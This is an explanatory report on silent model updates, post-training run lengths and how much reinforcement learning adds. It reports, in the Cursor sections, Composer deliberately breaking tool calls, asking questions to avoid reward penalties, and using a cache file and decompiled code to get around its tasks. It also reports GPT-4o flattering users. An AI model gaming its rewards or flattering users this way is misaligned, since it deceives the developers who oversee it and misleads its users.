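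False alarms become the main difficulty once the test runs continuously. The log probabilities fluctuate even if the model stays the same, because servers batch each request with other users' requests and send successive requests to different chips. Shuffling allows for this noise, but a 5% threshold still produces a false alarm in one test out of twenty. The team monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour, for a combined 42.8 years of observation. That is about 375,000 comparisons, so a 5% threshold would have raised about 19,000 false alarms even if no model had changed.

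For live monitoring, the team therefore used a much stricter rule. It compared each run of 24 samples with the next, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would miss the change in the worked example above, where S was 0.2, but the changes it does flag are more likely to be real.

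The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 years of combined observation. The average rate would have produced about six, so the absence of any is unlikely to be luck and suggests that the versions OpenAI sells to developers under fixed names are fairly stable. This result doesn't show whether ChatGPT is stable, because OpenAI updates it separately.

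Nobody has confirmed those 37 changes. The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or software. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the provider had changed only the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens).

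### A test that needs only the words

Many APIs do not return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, presents a test that works without them. It uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature zero the model takes the most probable token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. For a few prompts, which the team calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small numerical noise decides between them. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The team proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit at a tie and vanishes everywhere else.

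The tester tries short random prompts three times each, keeps the ones that give more than one answer (border inputs), and samples those 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes three samples from each of five border inputs. A single prompt would often give false alarms, because if two words are equally likely, three samples all show the same word one time in four, and the other word seems to have vanished. Averaging over five prompts reduces this problem. In live use, the team counted a change only if the distance between the old and new word frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

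The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one: on 29 January the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. But the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the comparison is not evidence that silent updates are becoming more common. The endpoints were cheap, at an average of $0.38 per million input tokens, so they are a poor guide to frontier models.

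### New weights under an old name

Developers' own disclosures are better evidence for frontier models, and the fullest account of a weight update under an old name concerns GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a new version in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

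The update combined several changes that had each looked good when OpenAI tested them alone. One added a reward to RL based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

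BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reproduces OpenAI's release notes for the update, which did mention "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that the notes held too little information.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training. The release table in the previous section lists only three new OpenAI names for the same period (o1, GPT-4.5 and o3). GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came at a similar pace in 2026, 49 and 77 days apart. Some of OpenAI's apparent speed-up may therefore come from numbering updates that it would once have released under an existing name. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI describes the GPT-4o updates as changes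 to personality and helpfulness, whereas its models' pretraining loss improved markedly from GPT-5.3 on.

Xiaomi provides the clearest recent case of new weights behind an unchanged identifier. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, checked the official documentation of eight developers up to 1 October 2026. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and replaced it on 25 September with a version that repeated itself less, keeping the API name mimo-v2.6-pro. Xiaomi documented the swap, but a developer who ran the same program on 24 and 26 September would have used two different models.

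Companies name model versions differently. ByteDance puts a date in the identifier of its main Doubao model and sells a separate endpoint that is updated to new versions. DeepSeek serves its 13 August version of V4 Pro under the undated name deepseek-v4-pro.

### Changes outside the weights

A model's answers can also change because of the systems around it, such as routing. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, Anthropic could send it to Opus 4.8 instead. For those requests, a user would see Opus 4.8's answer under the Fable name. GPT-5 raises the same difficulty by switching between fast and slow answers.

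Faults in the serving system can look like a deliberate downgrade. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to requests sent to the wrong servers, corrupted output and a compiler bug. According to the company's status notes, quoted in Willison (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

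At its peak, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even the sensitive probability test would probably have missed a fault of that size. If 16% of responses are faulty, S can exceed 1.0 only if their log probabilities differ from the normal ones by more than 6 on average, a factor of about 500 in probability.

In spring 2026 Anthropic had another period of complaints, this time about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the tool, with the model's weights unaltered:

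- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because some users were waiting a long time for answers. It told users through a notice in the product, and reversed the change on 7 April after they objected.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
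- On 16 April it added a system-prompt line limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, so a tester sending fixed prompts there would have detected no change, but users of the tool did notice one. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had begun editing straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) judges that the symptoms she reported closely fit Anthropic's explanation, although the company's account does not confirm all her claims.

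Anthropic made the third change, a line setting a word limit, while preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7. The company retunes the tool for weeks before each model release, so any named release can also bring unnamed changes for users of older models. The word limit affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7.

| What changed | Documented case | Would fixed prompts sent to the API reveal it? |
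|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | No, if the developer updates only the app |
| Weights | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | Probably |
| Routing | Fable 5 requests sent to Opus 4.8 | Only if a prompt triggers the safeguards |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Code, March 2026 | No, because the tool sets it |
| Handling of past reasoning | Claude Code, March 2026 | No, because it needs a long session with a pause |
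| System prompt | Claude Code, April 2026 | No, because the tool adds it |
| Serving fault | Claude, August 2025 | Only if it affects most requests or is severe |

### Gaps in the record

No complete count of silent updates exists. The monitoring studies mostly cover open-weight models at hosting companies, and their methods do not work on consumer apps, where OpenAI made its GPT-4o updates. Developers' disclosures are biased toward updates that went wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their detailed accounts after users had complained, and an update that users liked or did not notice would rarely lead to one. The known cases therefore undercount silent updates and make them seem more likely to go wrong than they are.

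Access to word probabilities is also limited. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Access narrowed on 24 September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked the cheap one-token test there, though not on OpenAI's own API. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) obtained usable probabilities from 46 of the 105 model set-ups they tested. The border-input test does not need these probabilities, but it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first word the model produced.

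Old research papers are little help in reconstructing how models changed. Iacono checked 40 AI model studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, and only seven identified the exact version tested. He chose the studies for variety, so the share may differ across the field. A result reported only for "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4o" cannot be matched to a specific version that OpenAI served under that name.

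## Developers' accounts of how long post-training takes

Several developers have described how long their post-training runs took, which release dates and tests of a model's answers don't reveal. Some gave exact hours and costs. The reported durations range from five hours to several weeks, largely because the runs changed the models by very different amounts.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

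Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* gives the fullest account of how long each step takes. It covers Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor released in March 2026. Federico Cassano led the research at Cursor, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov works at Fireworks AI, whose servers ran the model during training.

Before a run starts, the developer collects tasks and builds environments. Cassano points out that public code on GitHub provides plenty of coding environments, because a model can install the software each project needs. Other tasks need more preparation, such as setting up a running database for the model to practise changing. Neither Cassano nor Dzhulgakov says how long this work took. Once the environments are built, each of Cursor's clusters can launch more than 500 virtual machines a second, so one cluster could launch 100,000 in about three minutes.

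Once the run is under way, four steps repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

| Step | What happens | Time at Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Generate rollouts | The model works through each task as it would for a user, in something like 50 turns | 5 to 10 minutes, more for long tasks |
| Score the rollouts | Automatic tests check the code, or another model grades it | Not published |
| Update the weights | The training servers compute the adjustment from the scores | 5 to 15 minutes |
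| Send out the new weights | The rollout servers receive only the changes, which are about 20 times smaller than the full one-terabyte model | Usually under a minute, including a pause of about 30 seconds |

To test for regressions while training continues, Cursor moves some GPUs to a separate deployment, loads a checkpoint there and runs it inside a fixed copy of its product. When it updates a model already in use, it sends the weights with the same technology it uses in training, so the deployment itself should take minutes.

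### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The fastest documented cycle is Cursor's "real-time RL", which learns from real users instead of simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues explain that a company can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than it can simulate the programmer. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit. The whole cycle, from collecting their reactions as rewards to deploying a tested checkpoint, takes about five hours, so Cursor can deploy a new checkpoint four or five times a day.

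In Cursor's comparison between user groups on Composer 1.5, the method increased edits kept by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%, and cut response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints or days these gains took, so the figures don't show the rate of improvement per cycle.

Cursor describes two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it lost nothing for code it had not written. Its rate of editing was falling steeply when Cursor's monitoring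 caught the problem, and Cursor changed the reward. In both cases people had to work out what had gone wrong and repair the training system, and the five hours don't include that work.

The method makes small adjustments to a model that already works well. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, which would leave no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use beforehand in simulated environments, where the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and a failure wastes only computing time. With a real user the model gets one attempt, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a very large batch. Cassano says that GPUs sit idle for long periods while the data comes in.

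The five-hour figure may also grow. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning only every few hours, and Cassano says Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle as tasks get longer.

### Twelve days of RL for DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives durations for a much larger change, the conversion of DeepSeek-V3's base model into two reasoning models. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by RL alone, for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

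R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with RL, using R1-Zero's outputs as a starting point for the first examples. This took about 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs, bringing the total for the two runs to 278 hours, just under 12 days. Including data generation, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours, which it prices at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate excludes salaries and the earlier experiments on a smaller model.

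Pretraining took far longer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives a rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, pretraining on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens took about 55 days and 2.66 million GPU-hours. The RL and data generation for R1 therefore used about 6% as much computing as the pretraining.

DeepSeek had also post-trained the same base model in a more conventional way to make V3, which it released in December 2024. Comparing V3 with R1 shows what the new recipe added.

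| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The gains are largest in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer, and much smaller on real software tasks. DeepSeek attributes this to the time needed to evaluate each attempt, which kept it from applying large-scale RL to such tasks. It suggested scoring attempts in the background, and Cursor now does this in its training.

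R1 came out 25 days after V3, but it may have taken longer than that to make, because V3's base model existed before V3's launch and DeepSeek could have started on R1-Zero earlier. The 12 days also leave out work that DeepSeek describes without saying how long it took. Human annotators rewrote reasoning traces in a more natural style, staff assembled about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, and an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test cases for coding problems. That last step, a small example of an improvement loop, was in use by January 2025.

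### Successive versions from one base model

Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Composer 2 came out in March 2026, and Composer 2.5 was available by 18 May, about two months later.

The first round of training brought the larger measured gain. On CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%, but Moonshot's own figure for K2.5 on that test is 73.0%, so most of this gain may come from the software Cursor ran the model in. Composer 2 improved most on the benchmark closest to its training tasks. These gains also include the effect of continued pretraining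 on code, so they are not all due to RL.

Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench than Composer 2 was tested on, so the 1.9-point difference between them is not a reliable measure of progress. Composer 2.5 did well in outside tests. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, it scored 63 on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65.

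Cursor kept the same base model for Composer 2.5 but changed the RL training. By late in a run, Composer solved most of its training tasks, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. For some of these, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and Composer must rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

Cassano says that if Cursor had started with pretraining, it would have taken "a very long time" to get a model to its users. Cursor has since announced a model that it pretrained itself. According to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, the model has over 1.5 trillion parameters, and Cursor pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs.

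OpenAI does not publish this kind of information about GPT-5 and its successors, but outsiders have tried to infer which versions share a base model. One method is to ask each model about events from successive periods. A dip in accuracy can show where the original training text ends and text added in later training begins. From these results, some observers infer that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share one base model, that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 probably share a newer one, and that GPT-5.5 has another. They are confident about GPT-5.5 but less sure that GPT-5.2 has a different base from GPT-5.1 or the same base as GPT-5.4.

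If these observers are right, OpenAI was still releasing new versions from GPT-4o's base 18 months after GPT-4o came out. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after only 28 days, about half the time DeepSeek needed just to pretrain V3, so OpenAI would almost certainly have been pretraining the new base while still post-training versions of the old one. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss only partly fits this account, because the marked improvement came with GPT-5.3, not GPT-5.2. The same observers suspect that the top-up of newer text went wrong in GPT-5.2 and that OpenAI redid it for GPT-5.3, which might explain why the improvement came late.

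### The shortest possible run

If each weight update in RL has to wait for fresh rollouts from the latest weights, the length of the tasks sets a minimum duration for the run. In a run of 300 updates, rollouts would take 50 hours with ten-minute tasks and 600 hours, or 25 days, with two-hour tasks. Scoring and the updates themselves would take additional time.

More GPUs allow a larger batch, since the rollouts in a batch run at the same time. But extra GPUs do little to shorten a single long rollout, because the model writes its tokens one after another and has to wait for its tools. *Laminar* (2025) and *Part II* (2025), two papers on faster training systems, both make this point. *Part II*, which describes ROLL Flash, also reports that rollouts typically take over 70% of training time.

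The slowest rollout in a batch determines how long each update takes. If one task in a hundred runs for two hours and the rest finish in ten minutes, a batch of 512 rollouts will contain at least one two-hour task more than 99% of the time. Nearly every update then takes two hours, and most of the hardware is idle for most of that time. Extra money can therefore pay for more runs in parallel but does little to shorten each one.

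DeepSeek made 16 updates from each round of rollouts, so it had to wait for new ones less often. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates needed only 650 rounds, which averaged 18 minutes each. With two-hour tasks, the same 650 rounds would have taken at least 54 days. The drawback is that the later updates in each round learn from rollouts generated with slightly older weights.

### Overlapping rollouts and training

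Most of the newer systems run the two stages at the same time. Rollout servers continuously start new tasks with the latest weights they have, and the training servers update the weights whenever enough finished rollouts are ready. Dzhulgakov says that simply alternating between the stages leaves about half of the capacity idle.

With two-hour tasks and ten-minute updates, an overlapping system could make 300 updates in about 50 hours, after a two-hour wait for the first rollouts. But the weights change about 12 times while each rollout runs, a lag researchers call staleness. Training on stale rollouts can push the model in the wrong direction, because they record the behaviour of an earlier version of the model.

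One common correction weights each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the current version of the model to its probability under the version that produced it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows why this can become unstable. If the current version makes each token 2% likelier, a 200-token rollout becomes about 52 times as likely (1.02²⁰⁰). A few rollouts with such large weights can dominate an update and make it very noisy. The paper caps the weights, which makes the updates steadier but introduces some bias.

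Developers can also limit staleness directly, and the training system in *DORA* (2026) has an adjustable limit. Such a limit brings back part of the minimum duration. If no rollout may be more than four updates old when it is used for training, a system with two-hour tasks can make at most four updates in two hours. The 300 updates then take about 150 hours, or just over six days, compared with 25 days without any overlap. *Laminar* notes that the best limit is hard to choose because rollout length often changes as the model learns.

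Another option is to give the rollout servers new weights in the middle of a task, as Cursor does. In an example from a talk on the website of AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, the early tokens of a response come from weights that are three updates old when training uses them, and the last tokens come from weights one update old. This lowers the average lag, though the early tokens stay stale.

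Throwing away the stalest rollouts is simpler, but it also introduces a bias, because harder problems tend to need longer rollouts and a rule based on total lag can remove too many of them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) splits that lag into the part that builds up while a rollout runs and the part that builds up while it waits in a queue. Its method counts the queueing time in full and discounts the running time according to how much the model has changed. In a small experiment, the method reached its best accuracy after 2 hours 54 minutes, sooner than both ordinary overlapping training and strictly alternating training.

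*APRIL* (2025) keeps the stages separate but starts more rollouts than it needs, stops the round when enough have finished, and saves the unfinished ones to continue later. This raised the rate of rollouts by up to 44%.

Evidence is mixed on how much overlapping the two stages reduces accuracy. *Part II* warns that a standard RL method can collapse when it learns from stale data. Gao, Zhao and colleagues also say in *RollPacker* that relaxing synchronisation can reduce accuracy. Dzhulgakov estimates the loss at perhaps a few percent and says that the extra computing more than makes up for it. His company sells this kind of infrastructure, but Composer 2 is evidence that the approach works on a model with a trillion parameters. Most large-scale RL systems for language models still alternate between the two stages, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement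 Learning* (2026).

### Which runs take weeks

People often say that a developer can rerun post-training in weeks. Published durations mostly support this for the training run alone, and many runs are shorter. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports RL runs of 9 to 38 hours on eight GPUs for models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, not counting failed exploratory runs. In another talk at AI Engineer, a speaker from Applied Compute, which trains specialised models for businesses, said that its runs take days and those of the large laboratories take several weeks.

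| Run | What it changed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's real-time RL | Small adjustments to a model in service | About 5 hours |
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | Reasoning in small models | 9 to 38 hours |
| Applied Compute | Specialised models for customers | Days |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero and R1 | From a base model to two reasoning models | About 12 days for both |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | More RL on an existing model | 21 days |
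| Large laboratories | Major RL runs | Several weeks |

By January 2025, DeepSeek could turn a base model into a strong reasoning model in 12 days of training. OpenAI's main releases that year were still 91 days apart on average, and Anthropic's 104. Even a run of several weeks would have fitted easily into those intervals, so the length of RL runs probably did not keep developers from releasing more often. The faster cadence of 2026 can therefore be explained without shorter runs, and longer tasks have been pushing run times up. Developers may instead have shortened the work around the runs or had more runs going at once.

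A specialist such as Cursor can reuse most of its environments from one version to the next, but the developer of a general-purpose model needs a much wider set. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, a guide to training one of its Nemotron models, warns that RL on a single environment leads to severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all environments at once gives stable gains. A laboratory that wants to improve only its model's coding therefore has to train again on a broad mix of tasks and check its other abilities for regressions.

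Environments also need repairs during a run. As Composer 2.5 improved, it found ways around its synthetic tasks. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out the deleted code it was supposed to rewrite. In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a piece of software. Cursor used AI agents to help monitor for such cases. DeepSeek had a similar problem with reward models, which score answers by predicting what people will prefer. Training against them for too long raised the reward while real performance fell, so the company used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates in R1's final RL stage.

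No developer has published a calendar complete enough to show whether building environments and testing take longer than the training run. For a specialist that already has its environments, the run could be the longest step. For a new flagship model, the surrounding work probably takes at least as long. Some of it overlaps with training, as Cursor's regression tests do, but a developer can test the final checkpoint only after the run ends. Anthropic retunes Claude Code for weeks before each model release. GPT-5.6's limited release, which the US government had requested, lasted 13 days, slightly longer than all of R1's RL training. Developers can also shorten safety testing under competitive pressure, which would bring releases closer together without faster training.

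## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

RL runs that last days or weeks could allow a release every month or two if each run noticeably improves the model. Researchers measure how much RL adds by comparing models whose base models are equally good, so that better pretraining can't explain the difference.

### GPT-4o and o3

The best-known comparison is by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who set the pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 beside capability scores for the same models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The table uses the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

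| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The two indices nearly agree on the two reasoning models, which Epoch AI scores at 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

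GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no reasoning training, scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 upgrade and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, but several other things changed in the 11 months between the two releases.

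Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses OpenAI's charts for o1 to separate two effects of reinforcement learning (RL). RL made the model better even when it wrote the same number of tokens as before. It also taught the model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, and this effect was much larger. However, the developer pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

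OpenAI also trained o3 to search the web, run code and use other tools while it reasons. AI Futures believes that OpenAI's reasoning training combines RL on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data.

The settings around a model can change its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, tripled its score on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official test software.

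Roughly 15.5 of the 22 points came with o1, when OpenAI introduced both large-scale reasoning training and long reasoning. The other 6.5 came with o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute as o1. Nobody can split the o1 gain between RL and longer thinking, because longer thinking didn't help much until the model had been trained with RL. The 22 points therefore measure everything OpenAI did after pretraining, plus the extra computation in each answer.

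OpenAI also measured the equal losses only on text from its own codebase, and two base models that predict that code equally well could differ on other subjects. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons across that change. This probably doesn't affect the comparison between o1 and o3, since both came after the change.

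### A controlled study of RL compute

A cleaner experiment trains one model many times and varies only the RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They held out 1,000 of a set of 53,000 mathematics problems and trained the model on the rest. Every 100 updates, the model tried each held-out problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers.

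They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the RL compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the best recipe the ceiling was 0.61, and B was about 2 in one version of the fit.

Suppose the model starts at a pass rate of 0.21, so it can gain at most 0.40. If B is 2, the pass rate reaches 0.41 at C_mid, 0.53 at twice that compute, 0.59 at four times and 0.60 at eight times. The first doubling after the midpoint adds 12 percentage points, the second about 6 and the third fewer than 2. With the model and the problems fixed, RL approaches its ceiling within a few doublings of compute.

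The curve is useful because a developer can fit it to the early part of a run and predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the prediction for 100,000 closely matched the result. DeepSeek also spent about 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, though on older chips and a much larger model. Khatri and colleagues made similar predictions for 16,000 GPU-hours from the first 8,000 and, with a larger model, for 45,000 from the first 16,000. Each prediction went only to two to three times the compute used for the fit, so the study doesn't show that a small trial can predict a run a hundred times larger.

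The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one set of runs, raising the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain well outside the 0.02 error margin that the team estimated from three repeated runs. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. For example, overlapping rollouts with training made the run more efficient without changing the final result much.

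The base model mattered most in the study, according to a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Khatri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that uses only part of its weights for each token. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. This fits Pachocki's view that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining has produced, and it means that the gain from RL depends on the base model.

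The study's measure is narrow because the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the tasks were mathematics, with some code in one experiment. Scores on outside benchmarks generally rose along with the pass rate, but with small batches they stopped improving while the pass rate kept rising. Khatri and colleagues left tasks with many steps, such as those coding agents work on, to future research.

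### Gains among open-weight models

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compares many released models instead of training one repeatedly. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts recent text, and then fitted the reasoning models' ECI scores to base-model perplexity and release date. The coefficient on the date estimates how fast models improve when the quality of the base stays the same.

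Ivanov estimated that progress outside pretraining was 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress outside pretraining was about 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mix of other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's use of its own code distorts its loss record.

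The 6.9 points combine the effect of RL with those of longer reasoning, better fine-tuning data, training on the outputs of stronger models and anything else that improved with time. The estimate comes from a regression on 19 models, which differ in many ways besides their release dates, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the closed frontier models. The result is still consistent with the GPT-4o comparison. It suggests that a developer that never improved its base model could make substantial progress for at least a year and a half.

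### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Whether that progress can continue depends on how much compute each further gain requires, and Ord argues that it requires a great deal. He compared two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one plotted against RL compute and the other against the length of the model's reasoning. Reasoning 100 times longer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the effect of reasoning 100 times longer.

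Later models fit the rule. Ord reads an OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 as showing that accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. The rule also implies that a tenfold increase in RL helps about as much as a threefold increase in thinking. On two benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance, which Ord would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training.

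He then estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the gain from a whole GPT generation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research estimated that a model would need to think about 1,000 times longer, or three factors of ten, for an equivalent gain. RL needs twice as many factors of ten, or 1,000,000 times more compute.

Such growth was feasible at first because RL started with almost no compute. The table shows the compute required, counting pretraining as 1 unit. The shares for o1 and o3 are Ord's illustrations, because OpenAI has not published its figures.

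| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total for ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (o1) | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 (o3) | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 (Grok 4) | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that its RL compute had reached the level of pretraining by July 2025. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that cheap gains from RL would then end. After that, developers would mainly have to let models think for longer.

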